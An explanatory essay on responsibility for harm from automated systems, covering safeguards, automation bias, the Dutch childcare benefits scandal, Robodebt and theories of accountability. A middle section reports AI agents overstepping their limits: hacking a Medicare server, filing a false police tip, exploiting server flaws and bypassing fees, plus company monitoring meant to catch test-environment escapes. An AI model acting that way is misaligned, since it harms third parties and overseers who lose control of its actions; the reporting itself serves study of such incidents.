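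Safeguards that use different evidence should be less likely to miss the same errors. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe two ways to catch statements that a model has made up. One is to ask the same question ten times. If the answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the model is probably guessing. The other is to compare each claim with trusted documents and flag the answer if too few claims have support, such as three out of four when the threshold is 85%. If the documents cover the subject, this comparison can expose an error that the model makes every time, which repeating the question can't.

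Anyone who combines two safeguards should test the second on harmful outputs that the first missed. The second might miss only 10% of all harmful outputs but 60% of the ones that the first missed.

### One harmful answer in 100,000

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, and a million of them would be harmful without safeguards. Three independent layers of safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful answers would let through 1,000 a day, or 365,000 a year. That is one in every 100,000 answers. If all three layers missed the same cases, 100,000 harmful answers would get through each day.

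Tests before release can easily miss harmful answers that occur at a rate of one in 100,000. A sample of 10,000 typical answers has a 90% chance of containing none. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000, a tester would have to examine about 300,000 answers, as many as the service produces in less than five minutes, and find no harmful ones.

At the same rate, the supermarket chain, with 20,000 applications a year, could expect one harmful summary every five years, and its managers might sensibly conclude that the tool was safe. Only a supplier that can see many customers' results could notice the total number of harmful summaries, just as only such a supplier could notice that every employer was rejecting the same applicants.

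### Whether human reviewers catch harmful outputs

Many organisations rely on a person to catch what the software misses. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that research on accountability often invokes human oversight without stating who reviews the output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. They also point out that fluent answers encourage people to rely on them, whether or not the answers have any support. Unlike a database, which returns nothing when it has no matching record, a language model can produce a polished paragraph without any supporting information.

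In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of reliance by asking 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right on 80% of scans when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the scans where the suggestion was wrong and their own judgement was most needed.

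People who review job applications can also adopt an AI system's preferences. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, people chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time. The participants were not hiring for real jobs, so professional recruiters may be more resistant to biased recommendations, or less so if they have hundreds of applications to read.

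People sometimes trust a system too little. Osoba and colleagues discuss child welfare staff who overrode their software more often than the evidence justified. An organisation therefore can't assume which way its reviewers err. It can test them by occasionally giving them outputs it knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch.

Harmful outputs are harder to catch in review because they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task much like screening baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

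Suppose the chatbot's provider adds a monitor that flags 90% of the 1,000 harmful answers each day and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The reviewers receive 900 harmful answers among about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged answers is harmful. At two minutes each, reading them all takes about 420 people working eight hours a day. If the reviewers miss 30% of the harmful answers, as in the tool experiment, 370 a day still get through, including the 100 that the monitor doesn't flag. The 30% comes from a very different task, but the number of false alarms doesn't depend on it.

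### The cost of finding out late

A fault that causes 1,000 harmful answers a day will cause 72,000 if nobody notices it for 72 days. Anthropic took that long to find the false police tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates the tip to 18 July and its discovery in the company's test logs to 28 September. Late detection also means that the people affected can't protect themselves, because they don't know that anything has happened.

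Both incidents took about twelve weeks to reach the organisation affected, but the time went in different ways.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 19 June | 18 July |
| The company finds or records it | by 12 August (up to 54 days) | 28 September (72 days) |
| The company tells the organisation affected | 10 September (at least 29 more days) | 7 October (9 more days) |
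| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The size of that review can excuse some delay in finding the breach, but not the four weeks OpenAI took to send an email about it after recording it. OpenAI sent the email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where Services Australia first saw it about 36 hours later. According to Information Age, another week passed before the prime minister's office knew, so the government also added to the delay.

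The direct effects seem to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". But he called the hack "unacceptable" and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026).

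The delay also added a risk. For 83 days, Services Australia ran a server with a weakness that let outsiders give it commands without a password. OpenAI knew about the weakness for at least the last 29 of those days. Anyone else who found it in that time could have used it with worse intentions.

The Philadelphia police found the tip in their website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. They still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and Fortune quotes their statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". A false tip that the sender withdraws within an hour wastes at most an hour, and slow detection does no harm if there is nothing to detect. Together, the false tip and the slow detection could have sent detectives after a nonexistent suspect for weeks, which meets the strict test for compounding. A spam filter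 prevented this, but nobody had installed it to catch an AI company's mistakes, and it might also block a tip from a real witness.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) judges that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". The others included running commands on a server through a software flaw and reaching data without paying the required fee. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) explains that most of the cases came from a review that began in July with cybersecurity tests. The review looked for the most severe incidents before milder ones. That order is sensible, but minor harms are found last, and a company can't always tell from its own logs which harms are minor to the people affected.

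Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program the company had already built to detect models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, which is far better than finding the action in a log ten weeks later. But it would probably have missed the police tip, because the model that wrote it was meant to have internet access and filling in a form is not an escape. According to Rijo, newer tooling blocked every case in the October report. This is encouraging, though cases the company already knows about are the easiest to block. Anthropic did not publish how many incidents it found or how many transcripts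 it reviewed, so outsiders can't estimate how often such incidents occur.

Companies also don't find every problem themselves. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) describes how the research lab Transluce used data on the open web to trace agents that appeared to come from OpenAI. Transluce found a failed attempt to hack a US Department of Education website, and activity on other government sites that it could not always attribute to a particular company. An agency that finds such activity in its logs may not know which company to ask for an explanation.

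## One case traced from design to redress: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the debts, evictions and divorces that followed. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the government's compensation agency has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

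From 2013 to 2019, a risk-scoring model helped decide whose claims officials would check. The benefits agency, Toeslagen, which was then part of the tax administration, built, trained and used the model, so one organisation was provider, integrator and deployer. Parliament, which had written the law, and the courts, which upheld a severe reading of it, also contributed to the harm.

### The decision to hunt fraud

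The benefit, introduced in 2005, covers part of the cost of registered childcare. Parents estimate their income, receive an advance, and settle the difference later. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a later parliamentary inquiry, said this put large financial risks on families and the law had no hardship clause to let officials depart from the rules.

Paying first and checking later also left the system open to abuse. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) on the agency's use of nationality, describes the political response. The agency focused increasingly on fraud from 2011, and more so after the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. According to Amnesty International, the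 authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them an incentive to reclaim money whether or not an accusation was correct.

The agency had begun to treat mistakes and fraud as one problem. No harm had accumulated yet, but this confusion could carry over into everything built on it.

### What the model learned from

Agency staff built the model in 2013 from examples of correct and incorrect claims. The junior finance minister told parliament in November 2021 that most of the first examples were claims that officials had already checked by hand (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). In a second letter that December, the minister added that some of the examples came from the forerunner of the agency's fraud register (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

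This is a documented case of propagation, because past decisions went directly into the model. The number of wrong decisions is unknown, but officials at the time could treat a whole claim as unjustified because a parent had left a small part of the family's own contribution unpaid. A model trained on their decisions would learn to find claims that failed a very strict test. Failing that test is a poor proxy for fraud, a problem Suresh and Guttag call measurement bias.

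Staff also gave the model an indicator for whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because, in their experience, applicants without it made more mistakes. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. The indicator did not show whether a foreign applicant was living in the country lawfully, although entitlement depended on this. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

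Each month the model gave every pending claim a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for. A later analysis, which Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) sent to parliament, found that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those checked. It also highlighted a second indicator linked to nationality, the age of a person's citizen service number, which the agency had included to estimate how long someone had been in the country.

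No single indicator could put a claim in the top group. Most people selected would probably have stayed in that group if one indicator had been different, so removing only the nationality indicator would have spared relatively few of them. The evidence of discrimination is strong, but the number of people checked only because of their nationality is unknown.

### Did the model reinforce its own errors?

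The model learned from its own selections. According to the November letter, the agency used the results of checks the model had triggered as new training examples. It also added the results of checks on people whom officials had put on a watch list, which meant that officials manually checked every claim or change those people made. So a feedback loop existed, but it counts as reinforcement only if it strengthened the original defect.

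From what is known, however, the nationality indicator lost weight as the model received more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch nationality. Some of these examples came from randomly chosen claims, which can help to correct a feedback loop. The ministry suggests that clearer instructions, some in other languages, may also have reduced mistakes. The agency removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent benefit model after April 2019.

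A fall in nationality's weight doesn't prove that the disadvantage fell as much. According to the December letter, the indicators affected one another, and a new one could make an old one redundant. The age of the citizen service number could therefore have produced some of the effect that nationality had produced before. The agency also didn't document the model's training before March 2016, so nobody can reconstruct the first three years. The records described in these letters don't establish whether the loop strengthened or weakened the effect of low income and single parenthood.

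The scores also propagated further than parliament had been told. In December 2021 the ministry wrote that investigations into suspected organised fraud had not used the model. In April 2022 it corrected this, saying that a screening team had added the scores to its assessments and could pass them on to those investigations. The tax administration had already told the data protection authority much the same, and the authority had published it in 2020. A later review by the accountants PwC found, however, that sharing the scores with other bodies had not directly led to corrections or to benefits being stopped.

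### Officials without reasons, a rule without exceptions

The officials who checked the claims didn't know a case's score or why the model had selected it. They compared the claim with the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. Families already receiving the benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase.

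A human check can stop an earlier error from causing harm, and here it sometimes did. *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the agency's count of outcomes for 26,054 childcare selections from 2014 to 2019, found that officials left the benefit unchanged in 30% of cases, raised it in 7%, lowered it in 24% and stopped it in 39%. The average change was a cut of €4,488, or 45%, for a total of about €117 million. Some of this money had never been paid out, so not all of it was reclaimed. By the final settlement, about 530 days later on average, awards were €1,021 higher than after the checks, which suggests that some cuts were too large.

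Parents could lose the benefit by not replying to the agency, as well as through error. The law required the agency to send a reminder before it stopped paying someone who hadn't fully answered its first letter. In 6,699 of the 10,181 stopped cases, the agency sent a first letter but no reminder. Some of those parents may have answered in full, in which case the law didn't require one. The ministry also admits that when parents' documents went missing inside the agency, officials wrongly corrected the benefit.

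The all-or-nothing rule made checks so dangerous. Suppose a family received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of its own share. Under a proportionate rule, a check might cost the family a few hundred euros. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family would lose nothing without a check, but could have to repay the full €10,000 if checked. By punishing trivial gaps, the rule compounded the harm of selecting people for checks partly by nationality. This mechanism is well documented, and the ministry itself has said that people with the highest scores had a greater chance of a large correction because officials applied the law too strictly. The total size of the effect is unknown because nobody has reassessed the individual files.

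The size of the debt could then cause further harm. Officials sometimes labelled a parent as acting with "intent or gross negligence" because the debt exceeded a certain amount. Parents with that label could not get a payment plan based on what they could afford, and the tax administration sometimes refused to take part in settling their other debts. Some fell below the subsistence level. Parents received this label in 3,085, or 12%, of the childcare cases the model selected, compared with 1% of the rent benefit cases, where the sums were much smaller. An unpaid €200 could thus become a €10,000 debt, which officials could treat as evidence of bad faith and so rule out affordable repayment. The rules that made these harms compound are on record, but the figures don't show how many labels were based on the amount alone.

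Some families owed far more. In a 2024 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a member of the inquiry cited a letter demanding €125,000 within a short time.

### Appeals, fines and compensation

Appeals should have stopped small errors from growing, but the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, itself applied the all-or-nothing approach from 2011 to October 2019. Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire* reports that the court has since said it regrets not abandoning this approach sooner. The 26,054 selections led to only 1,619 formal objections and 206 appeals, and an appeal took 292 days on average. Amnesty International found that parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

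Outside scrutiny was slow too, partly because the tax administration gave the data protection authority wrong information. In July 2017 the administration told the authority that it held no data on applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The agency's director admitted in April 2019 that this had been incorrect or incomplete. The authority published its findings in July 2020 and fined the finance ministry €2.75 million in December 2021. It fined the ministry a further €3.7 million in April 2022 over the fraud register. By then the model had been out of use for more than two years. The harm had grown with each month of delay, because each monthly selection added another batch of families.

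Compensation began in 2020. The government promised recognised victims €30,000 each, with more for those who could show greater losses, and nearly 70,000 parents applied. It had set aside about half a billion euros, but the expected cost has since grown more than tenfold. The compensation process is still not finished in 2026. The agency said in December 2024 that the government had yet to decide whether people deserved compensation solely because the model had selected them.

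### How much of the damage came from the model

The law, the officials and the courts could have done most of this harm without any model, and the best evidence for that view comes from the agency. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports a review of 2,400 old files, half selected by the model and half by other means. The reviewers were officials who had not handled the model's cases, and two professors validated the design and results. The agency had checked the people in the childcare comparison group because their benefit was large.

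| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Agency asked for evidence | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| Reminder sent after an incomplete reply or none | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Parent objected or asked for a review | 67 of 600 | 81 of 600 |
| Objection or request succeeded | 46 of 67 | 51 of 81 |
| Official flagged the parent for future manual checks | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
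| Later recognised as a victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

The two groups had similar outcomes, and where they differed, the model's group often did slightly better. The model's group did get more flags for future checks, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the flags rarely had much effect, and officials asked for new evidence in only 7 of the 233 cases.

This is good evidence that officials treated people no more harshly because the model had picked them. It can't settle whether being picked did harm. The researchers deliberately drew equal numbers of stopped, lowered, unchanged and raised benefits for both groups, so the sample could not reveal whether the model's selections ended in a stopped benefit more often. It also compared people who were checked with other people who were checked, and left out everyone who escaped a check altogether. (The comparison group for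 rent benefit proved unsuitable, as the agency acknowledges.)

The totals support the objection more strongly. The agency counted 4,451 recognised victims among the 20,022 people the model had selected over childcare benefit. These were about one in nine of all victims recognised so far, though the share may be a little higher because the count dates from January 2024. Most victims must have come to the agency's attention in other ways, such as through investigations of whole childcare organisations. Amnesty, whose report is highly critical of the model, calls it a "small but important" part of the scandal.

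The number of checks also depended on how many officials were available. Without the model, officials would presumably have checked roughly as many families but chosen them some other way. The model therefore mainly affected who suffered, by steering checks towards single parents, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality. Those families were often the least able to repay several thousand euros, so the model could plausibly have increased the harm without increasing the number of checks, though nobody has measured this.

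The 2024 inquiry concluded that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and to the law, according to the Tweede Kamer. The government has also admitted to institutional racism, but the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the national human rights institute, notes that this admission concerned the fraud register. It would therefore be wrong to attribute all the discrimination in the scandal to the model.

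### Robodebt did similar harm with simple division

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used no machine learning. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits. Suppose someone was unemployed for six months and earned A$26,000 in the next six. The calculation assigned them A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which they had earned nothing and were fully entitled to benefits. The government then treated the difference as a debt unless the person could disprove it, often with payslips several years old.

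When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million of this. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. The harm was mostly aggregation, because the scheme applied one false assumption to hundreds of thousands of people, although the demand for old payslips made that assumption much harder to correct.

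Automation arguably mattered more in Australia's Robodebt scheme, even though the calculation was far simpler. The Dutch model selected cases for officials to decide, whereas Robodebt calculated the debts itself and removed much of the human checking that had previously limited the number of demands. A system's sophistication is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it can do. Amnesty International recommends banning self-learning algorithms from government decisions with legal effects, but such a ban would not have covered Robodebt.

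The comparison suggests that the Dutch model caused some of the discrimination and some of the difficulty parents had in learning why they were under suspicion. The debts were so large mainly because of the law and the way officials and judges applied it. The agency removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018, but for another year parents could still lose a whole year's benefit over a small unpaid contribution.

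## What it takes for an organisation to be responsible

After the Dutch benefits scandal, the cabinet resigned, the finance ministry paid fines, the Council of State expressed regret, and the government began compensating parents. Each took responsibility in some sense, but none of this shows who was to blame for a particular family's debt. A minister can resign over a predecessor's decision, and a government can compensate people without proving that any official behaved badly.

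### Five meanings of "responsible"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often reduce responsibility to who has to pay. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates several meanings of the word, building on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Suppose the hiring tool's text extractor drops the last page of a résumé, and the supermarket chain wrongly rejects the applicant.

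Causing harm is the broadest meaning of responsibility. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. This test works well when faults overlap. For the applicant who should have scored 62, the extractor's fault and the model update both count as causes, because either one, combined with the chain's cut-off of 60, was enough to reject her.

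A duty is a task or obligation that comes with a role. Porter and colleagues say a duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable, and compatible with the person's other duties. If a manager tells a recruiter to read every file carefully and to finish 400 files by Friday, the recruiter's duties don't meet this standard.

Someone is blameworthy only if they caused the harm, could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or a standard of care. Porter and colleagues call this moral accountability. In law and government, however, accountability usually means a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. For example, an airline is accountable to crash investigators even if its crew did everything right.

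Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. To win a negligence claim under English or American law, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covers. An employer can also be liable for an employee's wrongdoing at work, even if it trained that employee carefully.

Liability doesn't always fall on the people most at fault. Porter and colleagues imagine a fatal collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one. Salt has built up on the crewless ship's cameras, and its software fails to recognise the other vessel. Tracing that failure to someone's decision about the software would be very hard, so a lawyer for the victims' families might prefer to sue over the badly maintained cameras. In a real case, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's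 safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. She alone bore criminal liability, although engineering failures were well documented.

Fear of blame can also get in the way of finding causes. NHS England has advised people investigating patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because it suggests blame and liability. Porter and colleagues reply that causing harm is necessary for blame but not sufficient, so investigators can look for causes without accusing anyone.

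### Many hands

When many people contribute to a result, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The usual responses are to blame whoever is in charge, which can punish someone who couldn't have known what was happening, or to blame the whole group, which treats a clerk who objected the same as the manager who ignored her. Thompson thought both distort responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person caused and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

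In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson rejects several common excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" can't be valid, because every possible replacement could say the same and nobody would be responsible. "I didn't know" fails if mistakes of that kind were likely. An executive who rewards a drilling crew for finishing quickly doesn't need to foresee which safety step they will skip to be responsible for it. "I had no choice" usually means the choices were unpleasant. Regulators may have had to allow risky deep-water drilling, but they could still have made oil companies spend more on safety.

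Even without these excuses, the harm can be far greater than anything the individuals did wrong. Thompson's remedy is to make named people responsible for monitoring how the organisation works and for correcting any flaws they find, or recommending corrections. If they fail, others will know whom to blame. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because the people who know an organisation best often have friends there. Thompson admits that his solution to the problem of many hands involves adding more people.

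The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996 and described three further barriers to accountability. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it. Air Canada blamed the computer after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

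Psychologists use the similar phrase "diffusion of responsibility" for a different problem, people's tendency to feel less responsible when others could also act. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could. If several bystanders had really been there and done nothing, it would have been clear that all of them had failed to help. Conversely, every engineer on a project may feel deeply responsible for an accident that nobody can trace to anyone's decision. Naming one person to act can reduce diffusion, but solving the problem of many hands also requires records of who decided what.

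### Whether an organisation itself can be blamed

In March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. The manslaughter case against the company still collapsed, because English law at the time required proof that a sufficiently senior person was personally guilty.

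The philosopher Philip Pettit discusses the disaster in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) and argues that a company can be responsible in its own right. To be responsible, it must face a significant choice, one between options that are better and worse or right and wrong, be able to understand and judge those options, and have enough control to act on its judgement. The software firm could meet all three conditions when it decides whether to release the hiring tool, provided its test results reach the people who decide and those people can stop the release.

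An individualist will object that a company acts only through people. If a manager presses the button that releases the tool, the manager controls the release, and the company seems to have no further control of its own. Pettit replies by showing how a group can reach a judgement that none of its members holds. Suppose the software firm will release the tool only if a committee of three finds it reliable, fair and safe with private information. The committee decides each point by majority vote.

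| | Reliable? | Fair? | Safe with private information? | Should the firm release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
| Carla | no | yes | yes | no |
| Committee | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The firm releases the tool although every member thinks it shouldn't. Each can truthfully say that they objected on one point and that their colleagues outvoted them.

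Pettit answers the point about control by comparing a firm to water boiling in a sealed flask. When the glass breaks, one molecule strikes the weak spot, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a firm can organise its work so that somebody will release the tool, even though a particular manager presses the button. The firm and the manager both have control, so blaming the firm doesn't excuse the manager.

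The reply is convincing about judgement, since the firm's verdict isn't the sum of its members' verdicts. But people wrote the voting rule and could have changed it, so some of what looks like the group's fault may be theirs. The fault won't always be theirs, because they may have left years ago, after the rule had worked well. Joel Feinberg had already allowed for such cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* lists the four kinds of group liability he distinguished, one of which rests on a fault of the group that isn't a fault of each member.

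A firm might also try to escape blame by staying badly organised, so that test results never reach the people who decide. Pettit argues that there can be good reason to hold a group responsible before it fully meets the conditions, much as parents do with teenagers, because this encourages it to develop the abilities it lacks.

The dispute over whether organisations are moral agents matters little for some purposes. Thompson points out that a court can fine a company without settling it, and that individual members bear the cost either way. The dispute matters more when all the members have good excuses, because the organisation may then be the only one left to blame.

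### Machines whose behaviour nobody can predict

Pettit's conditions require understanding and control, and the makers of a system that learns from data may lack both. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that this can leave nobody responsible. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for normal use, because the manual tells the operator what the machine will do. No manual can do this for a machine that changes its own rules during use. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a child. The programmers never wrote a rule about galloping, and the parents couldn't have expected it. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

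People can be responsible without predicting each action. The manufacturer may not foresee that its robot will gallop, but anyone who sells families with children a robot that changes how it moves can foresee collisions. Matthias concedes in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate issue. For an organisation it is the central issue, because the organisation always controlled whether and how to sell the machine. Similarly, a chatbot's provider can't predict which answers will be harmful, but it can estimate how many will be.

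Matthias's argument also depends on the machine changing itself, but today's language models mostly change when somebody changes them. An agent's stored memory can alter its behaviour too, but a developer chose to give it that memory.

A gap in responsibility remains when even the kind of harm was unforeseeable. An integrator could hardly have known that training a model on insecure code might make it hostile in unrelated conversations until Betley, Tan and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment* in 2025. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on what researchers have published and on what an organisation could have learned by testing.

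Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people. He starts with a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an answer, because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have an obligation to guard against. If an AI system drives the lorry, many people may owe such an answer, including engineers, testers and the designers of the warning signals.

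This is a good reply to the claim that nobody has to answer for the harm, but it doesn't settle whom to blame or who should pay. An injured person may get sincere explanations from twenty people and still receive no money. Kiener accepts that having so many responsible people is itself a practical problem.

### How careful is careful enough?

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the standard of reasonable care into algebra, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. On his formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if

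B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Courts rarely calculate these numbers, but the formula makes the reasoning clear.

Suppose the software firm could add a check that compares the number of pages an applicant uploads with the number extracted. The check would cost €100,000 a year and prevent a failure that otherwise has a 10% chance of happening each year. A failure would cost the firm's customers €800,000, because they would have to screen their applications again. The expected harm at this stage is 10% of that, or €80,000 a year, which is less than the cost of the check. But if we include applicants' lost wages and the effect of the bad scores on later training data, a failure costs €2.4 million in total. The expected harm is then €240,000 a year, which is more than the cost of the check, so leaving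 it out is negligent.

Whether the firm acted responsibly depends on which harms it has to consider. A firm can owe legal duties to people who aren't its customers, but the law generally limits its liability to foreseeable harm within the scope of a duty, and courts are often reluctant to make it pay for a stranger's purely financial loss. An applicant's lost wages could therefore count in judging whether the firm behaved well, even if a court would not make the firm pay for them.

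Strict liability makes an organisation pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. If the firm had to pay for all 240 of expected harm, it would save money by buying the check, and no court would have to decide how careful it should have been. But this works only if enough injured people claim. If a third of the harm leads to successful claims, the firm expects to pay 80 and has no financial reason to spend 100 on the check. It would have a reason only if it expected successful claims for at least 42% of the harm, which is unlikely when rejected applicants don't know that a page went missing.

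The law also restricts strict liability to certain products and kinds of harm. A 2024 EU directive applies it to defective software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination alone doesn't qualify, so the directive would help someone injured by a household robot much more than someone wrongly rejected by a hiring tool.

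The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set a broader standard but are not legally binding. A company that causes harm to people's rights should stop it and provide a remedy. One that contributes to harm should stop contributing, use its influence to reduce the remaining harm, and help with the remedy. If the harm is only linked to its products through a business relationship, the company should still use its influence but has no duty to provide a remedy itself.

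If the chain's tool discriminates against women, the chain causes the harm by rejecting them. The software firm contributes by supplying a tool that it trained on biased ratings. If the AI company's general model played no part in the bias, the company may be merely linked to the harm. John Ruggie, who wrote the principles, saw a continuum between contributing to harm and being linked to it. Where a company falls on that continuum depends partly on what it knew and what it did in response. If ten customers report the same bias to the AI company and it does nothing, it moves towards contributing.

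Under these principles, the software firm must also count harm to people who aren't its customers. The higher cost of a precaution doesn't by itself justify leaving people's rights unprotected, although a company that can't address every harm at once may deal with the most severe first. Of the three standards, the principles are therefore the best for recognising accumulated harm but the weakest for holding anyone accountable for it.

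### When the formula looks at one firm at a time

Hand's formula has a further difficulty when faults overlap. Suppose the software firm's extractor and the AI company's update would each be enough to cause the same wrongful rejections, which do 240 in harm. Each company can fix its own fault for 100. Making both repairs is worthwhile, since together they cost 200 and prevent 240 in harm. But either repair alone prevents nothing, because the other fault would still cause the same rejections. Each company can therefore show that its own repair would cost 100 and achieve nothing, which is a financial version of the excuse that someone else would have done it.

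If the faults compound, doing harm only when both are present, either repair alone prevents the whole 240. Each company is then negligent if it does nothing, but each may hope the other will pay for the repair. In both cases, a sensible judgement has to consider the companies together, and the cheapest solution may require them to share information or costs.

It also matters whether a single firm assesses its possible errors one by one or together. Suppose the extractor can lose text in twenty different ways, each with a 0.5% chance of happening in a given year, and one check that costs 100 would prevent them all. Preventing any one of these errors is worth 0.005 × 2,400, or 12, so a firm that assesses them one by one would never buy the check. But if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 9.5%, and preventing them all is worth about 230, more than twice what the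 check costs.

Safety engineers deal with this by starting from hazards. Nancy Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. In this example, the hazard is that the tool scores incomplete files without anyone noticing. The firm can foresee and prevent that without knowing which programming error will drop a page.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows what can happen when a manufacturer focuses on single errors. It gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. After an early accident, the manufacturer suspected a faulty switch, changed the design and declared the machine much safer, but the overdoses continued. Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents in 1993, described two software errors. One was also present in an older model, the Therac-20, but separate hardware prevented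 overdoses there. The Therac-25 relied on software for that protection, and an engineer could have foreseen the danger of this design without finding either error.

This strengthens Thompson's answer to the excuse of ignorance. An organisation should have known the conditions in which an error would hurt people, even if it didn't know which error would occur. But almost any system could be hazardous in some conceivable condition, so an organisation still has to decide which conditions are likely or serious enough to deal with.

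### Responsibility along a supply chain

A chief executive can usually order two departments of one company to share their records, but no one has that power over the software firm, the AI company and the supermarket chain. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which an organisation can't see who else is involved or what they do. The software firm knows its customers and the AI company, but may not know who labelled the AI company's data or what happens to its scores after the chain receives them. The companies may also be in different countries, under different laws.

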